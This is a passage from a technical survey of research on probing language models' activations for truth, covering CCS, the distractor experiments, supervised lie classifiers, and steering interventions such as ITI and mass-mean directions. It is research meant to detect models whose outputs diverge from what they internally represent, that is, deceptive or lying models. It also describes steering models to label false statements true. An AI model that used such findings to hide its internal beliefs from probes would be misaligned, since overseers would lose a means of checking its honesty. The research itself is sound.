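CCS beat calibrated prompting by 4 points on average, but T5 accounted for almost two thirds of that gain. Without T5, the average gain was less than 2 points. CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1.

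The direction that CCS finds transfers between datasets. Probes fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes fitted to each dataset separately. This counts against the idea that CCS merely learns which label is more common in a given task.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions answered incorrectly. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like the case they had in mind, in which the output is wrong but the activations still contain the right answer. However, they report in a footnote that correct answers in the same place had much the same effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual rather than because it was false. They did not test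 any model that was actively deceiving someone.

Another of their results raises doubts about the loss. They took the difference between the two activations in each pair and classified the pairs by the largest principal component of these differences. This method doesn't use consistency, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy, only about a point less than CCS.

### What else is consistent

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, using sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers reported, the probes had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, they gave sentences without "not" an average score of 0.968 and sentences with it 0.035.

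Normalization was supposed to prevent this. It may have failed partly because the probes in the reported results had a hidden layer, and giving two classes the same mean hides the difference only from linear probes. But Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with a variety of settings, so this may not be the whole explanation. They accept that a better normalization probably exists. Their main objection is that coherence can't distinguish truth from other properties that are just as coherent.

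One of their examples is the property of being believed by most people. The false statement "Humans have exactly five senses" has this property, and its true negation does not.

| What the probe detects | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence is true | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Most people believe the sentence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The sentence is true and most people believe it | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The CCS loss excludes some alternatives to truth, but not popular belief. A probe for popular belief can achieve as low a loss as a probe for truth, provided that most people have an opinion on the question. A probe for the third property on their list, being both true and widely believed, cannot. CCS compares the probe's outputs for a sentence and its negation, and when a truth is unpopular, neither sentence has this property, so the loss is high. They argue that the probability that a sentence has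 the property and the probability that it doesn't always sum to 1, which is correct, but both of those probabilities concern the same sentence.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, made the objection general. Let h assign 0 or 1 to each question in any way whatever, and let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is then

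[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0.

Every yes-or-no feature of the questions thus has a probe with a perfect loss. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any other set of answers, replacing p with 1 − p on both halves of each pair where the two disagree produces a new probe that gives the chosen answers and has the same loss. This requires a version of the loss that treats true and false alike, unlike the original, which is 1.45 when a probe calls both halves true and 0.65 when it calls both false.

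Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems show only that such probes exist as functions, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. They then tested which features CCS finds in practice.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In the first experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, IMDb film reviews and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. They fitted 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the random word every time.

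It isn't obvious how CCS can do this, because both halves of a pair end in the same word. Let s be 1 for "Shed" and −1 for "Banana". If the word simply adds a vector s·v to the activation, a probe that reads s·v gives both halves the same probability, which the loss penalizes. A probe can detect the word and still achieve a low loss only if the word also changes the effect of the label. The activation must therefore contain a term that is s·w when the label is "positive" and −s·w when it is "negative".

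Truth follows the XOR pattern too, since "The sentiment is positive" is true only if the label matches the review. CCS looks for directions that represent a match between the label and something else, and the loss doesn't depend on what that something is. The experiment suggests that Chinchilla's activations contain such a direction even for a meaningless word. The principal-component method also found the word, though it uses only the difference between the two halves, in which s·v cancels out.

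The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then said, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions gave equally clear results only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probe may only detect whether one of the words "positive" and "negative" occurs twice or each occurs once, rather than track Alice's opinion.

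The third experiment avoided that problem because its prompts contained no opinion on the passage being tested. The task was to name the topic of a passage, and worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though the probes still did fairly well on other topics. The principal-component method and a clustering method still gave the correct topic. This evidence is weaker than that from the first two experiments but more worrying, because these probes seem to have found the belief of a simulated character.

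Even without a planted distractor, harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers. If these methods had found the model's knowledge, the instruction should have made no difference. The effects were less systematic in other models.

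### Replies and repairs

Collin Burns had already defended the method against part of this criticism in 2022. He accepted that a model may have several truth-like features, but expected so few that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there are probably many, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

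A probe for an arbitrary feature would score about 50% on new questions, so the success of CCS on ordinary prompts still needs an explanation. Burns and colleagues suggest that CCS finds truth because truth is a salient feature. Once a contrast pair has removed most other differences, truth is often the largest one left. Farquhar and colleagues agree that CCS finds whatever is most prominent. They also find that CCS and the principal-component method give the same answers more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. The two groups differ over whether truth is reliably the most prominent feature, and the experiments show that adding a single sentence can change which feature is most prominent.

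This suggests removing the distractors before fitting the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes clustering the activations and normalizing each cluster separately. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", the part s·w is constant within each half of a cluster, so subtracting the mean removes it. This doesn't help against a simulated character whose beliefs mostly coincide with the truth, because removing the character's beliefs would tend to remove the truth too.

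In a forum post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues estimated a more than 95% chance that CCS would not directly help make AI systems safe, and a 70% chance that the same was true of the wider family of methods that rely on consistency without labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested a range of methods meant for tasks that people can't supervise in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and none performed reliably well on all three of their challenges.

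### Labelled statements on six topics

Other researchers returned to using labelled data. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue that a model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because this affects what text is likely to follow. For example, a writer who states that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this an old misconception.

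They assembled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they took true statements from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. Their classifier has three hidden layers, of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it isn't a linear probe, and its success wouldn't show that the model represents truth as a direction. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, which made it harder for the classifier to succeed by learning facts about one subject.

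For OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy at the best layer. For Llama-2-7B it averaged 83%, and the best layer was the middle one of 32, as expected for a property the model isn't trained to output. The same classifier reached only 54% on BERT's activations, and prompting OPT with five labelled examples also gave only 54%. In a check similar to a control task, Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. It reached only 62.5% on its own training data, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so it couldn't simply memorise the statements.

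Azaria and Mitchell then tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, about half of them true. Accuracy at the best layer was 64%, and the classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true. Raising the threshold for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value chosen using some of these sentences, brought accuracy on the rest to 71%. Many of the generated sentences were not clearly true or false, unlike the statements from tables. For example, the human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although Azaria and Mitchell consider it true in winter.

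### Adding the word "not"

Two of Azaria and Mitchell's example statements contain a negation: "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Their classifier correctly rated both as false, but a classifier that rates every negated statement as false would do the same.

Levinstein and Herrmann ran the missing test by training similar classifiers on LLaMA 30b with the same data, then testing them on negated versions of the scientific facts and the statements about companies. About half of the negated statements were true. The table shows the range over three layers. For the last column, the training data also included the original statements about the tested topic and the negated statements about the other topic.

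| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Without extra training, five of the six scores on negated statements are below chance, so the classifiers were making systematic errors rather than guessing. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would give each negated statement the same answer as the original and score about 18%. The five scores lie between that and 50%.

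The extra training had a drawback, because a classifier that had seen "The earth orbits the sun" labelled true could be more inclined to call "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true as well. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that enough negated examples would produce better probes, but doubt that this would solve the underlying problem. From 2024, researchers explained the failure by a second direction in the model's activations, along which true and false statements swap sides when negated.

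The underlying problem is that researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them. This excludes statements such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". The true statements that remain also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people. A probe for any of these properties would score about as well as a probe for truth. If some labels reflect a popular error, a probe for popular belief would score better than a probe for truth.

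A researcher can remove some of these correlates by choosing the statements carefully. Removing all of them would require statements that are true but unverifiable or widely doubted, and nobody can label those with confidence. Supervised probes thus have a similar problem to CCS. Too many features fit their labels because the labeled examples are narrow, whereas in CCS too many features satisfy the loss itself.

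### Pushing activations towards the truth

Many of the false answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, so the dataset can at least partly separate truth from popular belief. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used it to fit linear probes, then tested whether the directions they found affect a model's output.

"Inference-Time Intervention" (2023) probed attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that bring in information from other tokens. Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. The paper turned the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark into 5,918 question-answer pairs, labelled each pair true or false, and fitted one probe to every head of LLaMA-7B. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs. A single probe on all the heads reached 84.4%.

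These figures are less impressive than Li and colleagues' 50% baseline suggests. The questions have on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers, so always answering "false" would be right about 56% of the time. Li and colleagues also split the question-answer pairs at random, so the training data could include other answers to a test question.

For the intervention they selected the heads with the most accurate probes, usually 48 of them. While the model wrote its answer, they added a vector to the output of each selected head at every token:

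head output + α σ θ,

where θ is the head's direction for truth, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α sets the strength. They scored the answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, since a model could be perfectly truthful by always answering "I have no comment". The table compares ways of choosing θ, each at its best strength.

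| Direction | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| CCS | 33.4% |
| Weights of the linear probe | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

The probe's weights separate true answers from false ones, but shifting activations along the difference between the true and false means changes the output far more than shifting them along the weights, as the six-point example would suggest.

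On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. In a multiple-choice version of the test, which checks whether the model gives a true answer the highest probability, accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. The intervention therefore improved the answers the model wrote much more than its ranking of given answers. When both methods used 5% of the questions, putting a few example answers in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention. Combining the two raised it to 51.4%.

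With the same directions, accuracy also rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. Their effect therefore isn't limited to the style of one benchmark. But α was 15 or 20 in the main experiments, which pushes the activations far outside their normal range. An effect at that strength doesn't show that the model normally uses these directions to choose its answers.

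TruthfulQA also contains spurious correlates of truth. "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some questions, and a probe could learn to label it true without any knowledge of the subject. In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark responded to such problems by building datasets of short, unambiguous statements.

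## October 2023: Marks and Tegmark on the geometry of truth

The truth probes of 2022 and 2023 left open whether a language model represents truth in the same way for every kind of statement. A probe that fails on statements containing "not" may have learned something other than truth, or its training data may have been too narrow. Marks and Tegmark built datasets of very simple statements, fitted probes to some datasets and tested the probes on others. They then checked whether the directions they had found affect a model's answers.

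The first version of their paper covers two models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-13B and its successor Llama-2-13B. The revised version, presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024, covers Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The revision also adds the condition "at sufficient scale" to the claim that language models represent truth linearly.

### Simple statements and probable wording

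Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only whether a factual statement is correct. A question followed by its correct answer, such as "What country is Paris in? France", has no truth value in this sense. They also exclude honesty about opinions. They chose facts that the models had very probably learned, so that a probe wouldn't fail merely because a model hadn't learned them.

| Dataset | Example | Statements |
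|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Zagreb is in Japan (false) | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in France (false) | 1,496 |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" (false) | 354 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" (true) | 354 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four (false) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two (true) | 1,980 |
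| Conjunctions | It is the case both that … and that … | 1,500 |
| Disjunctions | It is the case either that … or that … | 1,500 |

Marks and Tegmark removed some easy clues when they constructed the datasets. For the false statements about cities, they drew each wrong country in proportion to its frequency in the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. In the conjunctions, each of the two claims is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, independently of the other, so both are true half of the time. With a probability of ½ for each claim, only a quarter of the conjunctions would have been true.

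Marks and Tegmark also tested their probes on three collections of more varied statements from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies. Some statements in these collections are ambiguous, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable".

A language model learns to predict text, so a truth probe might only detect how probable the wording is. For Llama-2-70B, the truth of a statement correlates with the log probability of its text at 0.85 on cities and 0.95 on translations. Negation reverses this, with correlations of −0.63 on negated cities and −0.89 on negated translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the statement false. A probe that detects probable wording should therefore do well on the plain translations and badly on the negated ones.

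To measure this directly, Marks and Tegmark built another dataset, called "likely". It contains 10,000 texts generated by LLaMA-13B, each ending in either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. Most of these texts are neither true nor false, so a probe fitted to them learns to detect probable wording.

### Locating the relevant activations

To decide which activations to probe, Marks and Tegmark used their patching experiment with Toronto and Chicago. Three groups of activations shifted Llama-2-13B's answer towards "TRUE":

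- Activations over the name of the city, in the early layers. These probably encode which city it is.
- Activations over the last word of the statement and its full stop, up to the middle layers.
- Activations over the end of the whole prompt, which closes with "This statement is:", in the later layers. Passing these through the model's output layer gives words such as "true" and "TRUE", so they already encode the answer.

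The activations at the end of the statement are of interest because the model has read the whole claim by then but has not yet had to answer. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that these activations store the statement's truth value. For their probes, they took the activations over the full stop, from the last layer where they expected the truth value to be stored.

Patching alone can't confirm the hypothesis, because a swap transfers everything that differs between the two sentences, including the fact that Toronto and Canada often occur together. The location of this information also depends on the model and the topic. Llama-2-70B gathers information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for translations.

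### Plots of true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark then plotted the activations. Each LLaMA-13B activation vector has 5,120 entries, so they projected the vectors onto their top two principal components. In most of the simple datasets, true and false statements form separate clusters.

The separation of true and false statements along the top two principal components is better evidence than a perfect training score for a probe, which is easy to reach with thousands of dimensions. Principal components are computed without the labels, and in two dimensions a line can separate only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. In LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark also found that a linear probe could barely tell true statements from false ones after they removed the top few components.

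The design of the datasets contributes to this result. Most use a single template, so their statements differ mainly in their subject and truth. Marks and Tegmark restricted the number comparisons to values between 51 and 99 because the sizes of the numbers would otherwise have dominated the plots. The statements about companies are an exception, since they use three templates, and their top components mostly separate the templates. The plots show that truth, or something that correlates with it, is a large source of variation among similar sentences, though it may not be in ordinary text.

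For the plots, the models processed each statement by itself, without being asked whether it was true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues offer one explanation of why a model would still compute whether a statement is true. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to occur with other true ones, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

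### Statements and their negations

True and false statements do not separate along the same direction in every dataset. In the early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions are at right angles by layer 12 and line up in later layers. For number comparisons, the "larger than" and "smaller than" directions are opposite in Llama-2-13B but the same in Llama-2-70B. Llama-2-7B instead groups these statements by surface features, such as whether they contain the word "eighty".

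The first version of the paper lists three possible explanations:

- The model has no truth direction, only other features that happen to correlate with truth, such as the association between a city and its country.
- The model has a separate truth direction for each type of statement.
- The model has a general truth direction, along with other features whose correlation with truth changes sign from one dataset to another.

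Marks and Tegmark favour the last explanation, and a small calculation shows how it would produce the plots. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let a be 1 if the city and the country belong together and −1 if they don't. In plain statements a equals t, and in negated ones a equals −t. Now suppose the centred activation is

(p × t, q × a),

where p and q are the strengths of the two features. From false to true, the average activation moves by 2(p, q) for plain statements and by 2(p, −q) for negated ones. The cosine of the angle between these two directions is

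(p² − q²) / (p² + q²).

| Strength of truth, p | Strength of association, q | Angle between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 180° |
| 1 | 1 | 90° |
| 3 | 1 | 37° |

The angle shrinks as truth grows stronger relative to association, as in the successive layers of Llama-2-13B. It makes sense that truth develops later, because truth here is a times the sign of the sentence (1 if it is plain and −1 if it contains "not"). This is the XOR pattern again, so a model that starts with the association and the word "not" needs further non-linear steps before a weighted sum can recover truth. Conjunctions also fit this explanation, since Marks and Tegmark saw true and false conjunctions separate in LLaMA-13B about four layers later than the plain statements they are made from.

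The calculation also suggests how to find a better direction. A probe fitted only to plain statements has the direction (p, q) and gives a true negated statement the score p² − q². If association is the stronger feature, this score is negative and the probe wrongly classifies the statement as false. Fitting one probe to both plain and negated statements cancels the association and leaves (p, 0), the direction of truth alone.

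### The mass-mean probe

A different kind of interference arises when a feature is unrelated to truth but its direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark designed the mass-mean probe for this case. The corrected probe uses Σ⁻¹θ where, as before, θ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes.

Suppose the class means differ by θ = (1, 0), and an unrelated feature with a variance of 1 lies along (0.6, 0.8). With noise of variance 0.1 in every direction, the covariance within each class is

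Σ = [[0.46, 0.48], [0.48, 0.74]].

Its determinant is 0.46 × 0.74 − 0.48² = 0.11, so

Σ⁻¹θ = (0.74, −0.48) / 0.11.

This vector is perpendicular to the best boundary between the classes. It is tilted 33 degrees from the truth direction, which makes it almost perpendicular to the unrelated feature.

Linear discriminant analysis arrives at the same vector from a different starting point. It looks for the weights w with the largest ratio of separation between the classes to spread within them:

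(w·θ)² / (wᵀΣw).

For w = θ, the ratio is 1/0.46, or 2.2. For w = Σ⁻¹θ, it is 0.74/0.11, or 6.7, the highest possible. If the two classes are normally distributed and equal in size, the uncorrected probe classifies 77% of examples correctly and the corrected probe 90%. Marks and Tegmark prove that for two normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression also converges to Σ⁻¹θ as the amount of data grows.

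So the corrected mass-mean probe has no real advantage over logistic regression for classifying statements like those in the training data, but it also provides θ. Multiplying the classifying direction, (0.74, −0.48), by Σ gives (0.11, 0), which is θ up to a scale factor.

Marks and Tegmark use the uncorrected θ on datasets other than the training set. The correction removes the interference in the training data, and a dataset on another topic may have different interference.

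### From numbers to Spanish

Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to one or two datasets and tested them on all the others. With Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, probes fitted only to number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, whichever method they used. The two datasets share neither vocabulary nor sentence structure. Neither a feature for the sizes of numbers nor a truth direction that the model used only for comparisons would help with Spanish, so the result counts against the first two explanations of the plots.

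Fitting a probe to statements together with their opposites improved its transfer to other datasets. With statements about cities, most of the gain was on negated translations, so fitting a probe to sentences with "not" in one dataset makes it more accurate on such sentences in another. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, though neither kind looks much like the other datasets.

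Probes also transferred better in the larger models. In those models, the mass-mean probe was about as accurate as logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, but in the 7-billion-parameter model it was less accurate than both. The paper's first version included the claim that mass-mean probes generalized slightly better than the other methods, which the revision omits.

Probes fitted to the "likely" dataset were accurate on plain translations, where probable statements tend to be true, but scored below 50% on some of the datasets where probable statements tend to be false. So probable wording can't explain the success of the other probes.

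Marks and Tegmark simplified the transfer tests by centring the data and using probes with no constant term, which made the tests easier. When a centred dataset has about as many true statements as false ones, a threshold at zero falls roughly midway between the two classes. Someone checking a single statement has no such dataset to centre it on, and needs a threshold that works across topics. Marks and Tegmark found that many of their training sets didn't determine a good threshold, and left the problem to later work.

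### Changing the model's answer

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the directions affect a model's output by giving the model two translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third without a label. They added a vector to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, or subtracted the vector if it was true. None of the directions came from translations, so this is a harder test than the one used for Inference-Time Intervention, which took its directions from the benchmark it was tested on.

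Let PD be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. Write PD⁺ for true statements, PD⁻ for false ones, and PD⁻* for false ones after the intervention. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is

NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻).

An NIE of 0 means the answers did not change on average. An NIE of 1 means the model called false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The formula for turning true into false swaps the two classes.

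In LLaMA-13B, PD was −0.45 for false statements and 0.55 for true ones. Marks and Tegmark's best intervention on false statements had an NIE of 0.95, so it raised PD to 0.50. Their best intervention on true statements had an NIE of 1.41. On average, it moved the model from giving "TRUE" a probability of 77% to giving "FALSE" a probability of 92%.

The table gives the NIEs from the revised paper.

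| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
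| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | Contrast-consistent search | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| "Likely" | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
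| "Likely" | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Adding directions fitted to statements about cities shifted Llama-2-13B toward treating false translations as true. The normalized indirect effect was 0.77 for the mass-mean probe's direction and 0.13 for logistic regression's. The two methods classify translations about equally well, so classification accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how strongly a direction affects the output.

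The gap between mass-mean and logistic regression directions nearly disappears in the larger model. Averaged over both kinds of intervention and the four truth datasets, the normalized indirect effect (NIE) in Llama-2-13B is 0.72 for mass-mean directions and 0.24 for logistic regression. In Llama-2-70B the averages are 0.83 and 0.79.

Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated the experiment on Llama-2-13B with the mass-mean direction for statements about cities and their negations. They obtained NIEs of 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. Their probe accuracies matched the originals less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points.

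#### How large a push?

Logistic regression did poorly partly because of how Marks and Tegmark set the length of the vector they added. For a probe with weights w, they added the multiple of w that gives the average false statement the same score as the average true one. This vector is the projection of θ onto w, so its length is that of θ times the cosine of the angle between them. Unless w is parallel to θ, the vector is shorter for logistic regression than for the mass-mean probe. The 33-degree angle in the worked example would shorten it by only 16%, but in thousands of dimensions the angle could be much larger.

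In an appendix to the first version, Marks and Tegmark intervened on a single layer of LLaMA-13B and tried many multiples of each vector, which helps to separate the effect of length from that of direction. With directions fitted to cities, the best multiple raised PD for false statements from −0.45 to 0.23 for logistic regression and to 0.25 for the mass-mean probe, so length accounts for nearly the whole gap between the probes on these statements. It doesn't account for the gap on true statements, where logistic regression lowered PD from 0.55 to about zero at best and the mass-mean probe lowered it to −0.77.

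The best multiples were large, between 4 and 15 for mass-mean directions fitted to truth datasets and up to 47 for logistic regression. In the main experiments, Marks and Tegmark added the vector at about seven consecutive layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward. Both kinds of experiment therefore push activations well beyond the usual distance between true and false statements. So, like Inference-Time Intervention, they don't show that the model normally relies on these directions.

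### Why the difference in means steers well

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offers a theoretical explanation in a blog post, arguing that editing along the difference in means, θ, is optimal in the worst case. The idea is related to the theorem behind LEACE. Suppose later layers extract truth with a linear readout whose weights w are unknown. The readout can beat a constant guess only if it gives true statements a higher average score than false ones, so w·θ must be positive. Adding θ therefore raises the score of every useful readout.

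No other direction has this guarantee. In the worked example, the later layers might use the weights (1, 2). Adding the best classifying direction, (0.74, −0.48), would change their score by 0.74 − 0.96 = −0.22, making a false statement look more false.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes:

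w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ.

At λ = 0 the direction is the discriminant direction, and as λ grows it turns towards the difference in means. In the worked example, the angle between it and the difference in means falls from 33 degrees at λ = 0 to 20 degrees at 0.6 and 3 degrees at 10. Marks and Tegmark compared the directions at equal side effects, measured by how much each edit changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. This removes the objection that one direction does better only because its edit is stronger.

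They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in models from three families. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for classification was. For sentiment, however, a direction part of the way along the range steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means. This gain shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

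A penalty on large weights also moves the direction found by logistic regression toward the difference in means, which it approaches when the penalty is very strong. Consistent with this, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted without a penalty tend to find directions that fail under intervention. The paper tested directions for birth years in Llama-2-7B by transplanting the component along each direction from one person's activations to another's.

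How much the choice matters depends on the data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine between them was at least 0.94 (an angle of at most 20 degrees) in three of the four cases. For honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more, it was 0.80 (37 degrees).

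*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 48 combinations of model and dataset, found, however, that the difference in means had the weakest effect on model output of the methods it compared. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, had the next weakest effect, and the two largest effects came from more elaborate probes. Marks and Tegmark's ranking may therefore depend on their models and their very uniform statements.

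### Unexplained results and stated limits

The most puzzling result in the table is the large effect of the mass-mean direction from the "likely" dataset. It made the models label false translations as true, with an NIE of 0.70 in Llama-2-13B and 0.68 in Llama-2-70B, although the same direction is a poor classifier of truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it works because probable translations are nearly always true. But logistic regression on the same data had an NIE of only 0.05 in Llama-2-13B, so this can't be the whole explanation.

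The result exposes a weakness in the test, because Marks and Tegmark intervened only on plain translations, where a direction for truth and one for probable wording should push the answer the same way, and not on negated translations, where the two should push in opposite directions. The "larger than" results partly address this worry. The probability of those statements has little to do with their truth, yet their mass-mean direction still had NIEs of 0.71 and 0.79 in Llama-2-13B.

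Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data cut those effects to 0.26 and 0.53, even though it made the probe more accurate on translations. If opposite statements merely cancel an interfering feature, adding them should also have improved the intervention, as it did for cities. Marks and Tegmark cannot explain this result, or why the mass-mean probe for cities and their negations classified poorly in Llama-2-70B.

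Marks and Tegmark state two general limits. First, all their models belong to the Llama-2 family, so the results may not hold for others. Second, their statements are simple and uncontroversial, so nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to verify. The results therefore can't show whether the probes detect truth or one of these other properties, and Levinstein and Herrmann's objection about popular belief remains unanswered. The evidence for a general truth direction also comes from a handful of templates, and later tests on more varied material gave mixed results. For example, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that most directions specific to one domain steered a model towards truthful answers, while a general direction steered it away from them.

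## 2024 to 2026: how far one truth direction carries

Marks and Tegmark's results suggested that language models have a general truth direction, along with other features that correlate with truth in some kinds of sentence and with falsehood in others. Researchers have since tested whether such a direction works on negated sentences, in other layers, on harder questions and for other kinds of truth.

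### Two directions and the word "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a formula. They took statements on six topics from Marks and Tegmark and from Azaria and Mitchell, and paired each topic with a negated version. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for one containing "not". They model the activation as

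activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the mean activation for the dataset. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

They fit both vectors by least squares. Let d₊ be the difference in means between true and false affirmative statements, and d₋ the same difference for negated ones. If all four groups are equally large, the solution is

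t_G = (d₊ + d₋) / 4 and t_P = (d₊ − d₋) / 4.

For statements about cities, τp is 1 if the city and the country belong together and −1 if they don't, so t_P could be the association feature that Marks and Tegmark had suspected. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements learns the mixture t_G + t_P, which explains the failure on negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann found.

The test used layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and held out each topic in turn. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones.

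Bürger and colleagues tested whether two directions are enough. For each dataset, they averaged the centred activations of the true statements and of the false statements separately, then computed the principal components of these averages. The first two components explained over 60% of the variance and nearly matched t_G and t_P (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations produced no third large component.

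However, the top two components would explain at least a sixth of the variance whatever the data, because there were few averages to explain. Centring makes each dataset's true and false averages exact opposites, so twelve datasets give at most twelve independent vectors. The observed share is well above a sixth, but it leaves up to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of the remainder is specific to particular topics. After the researchers removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but not about the other topics.

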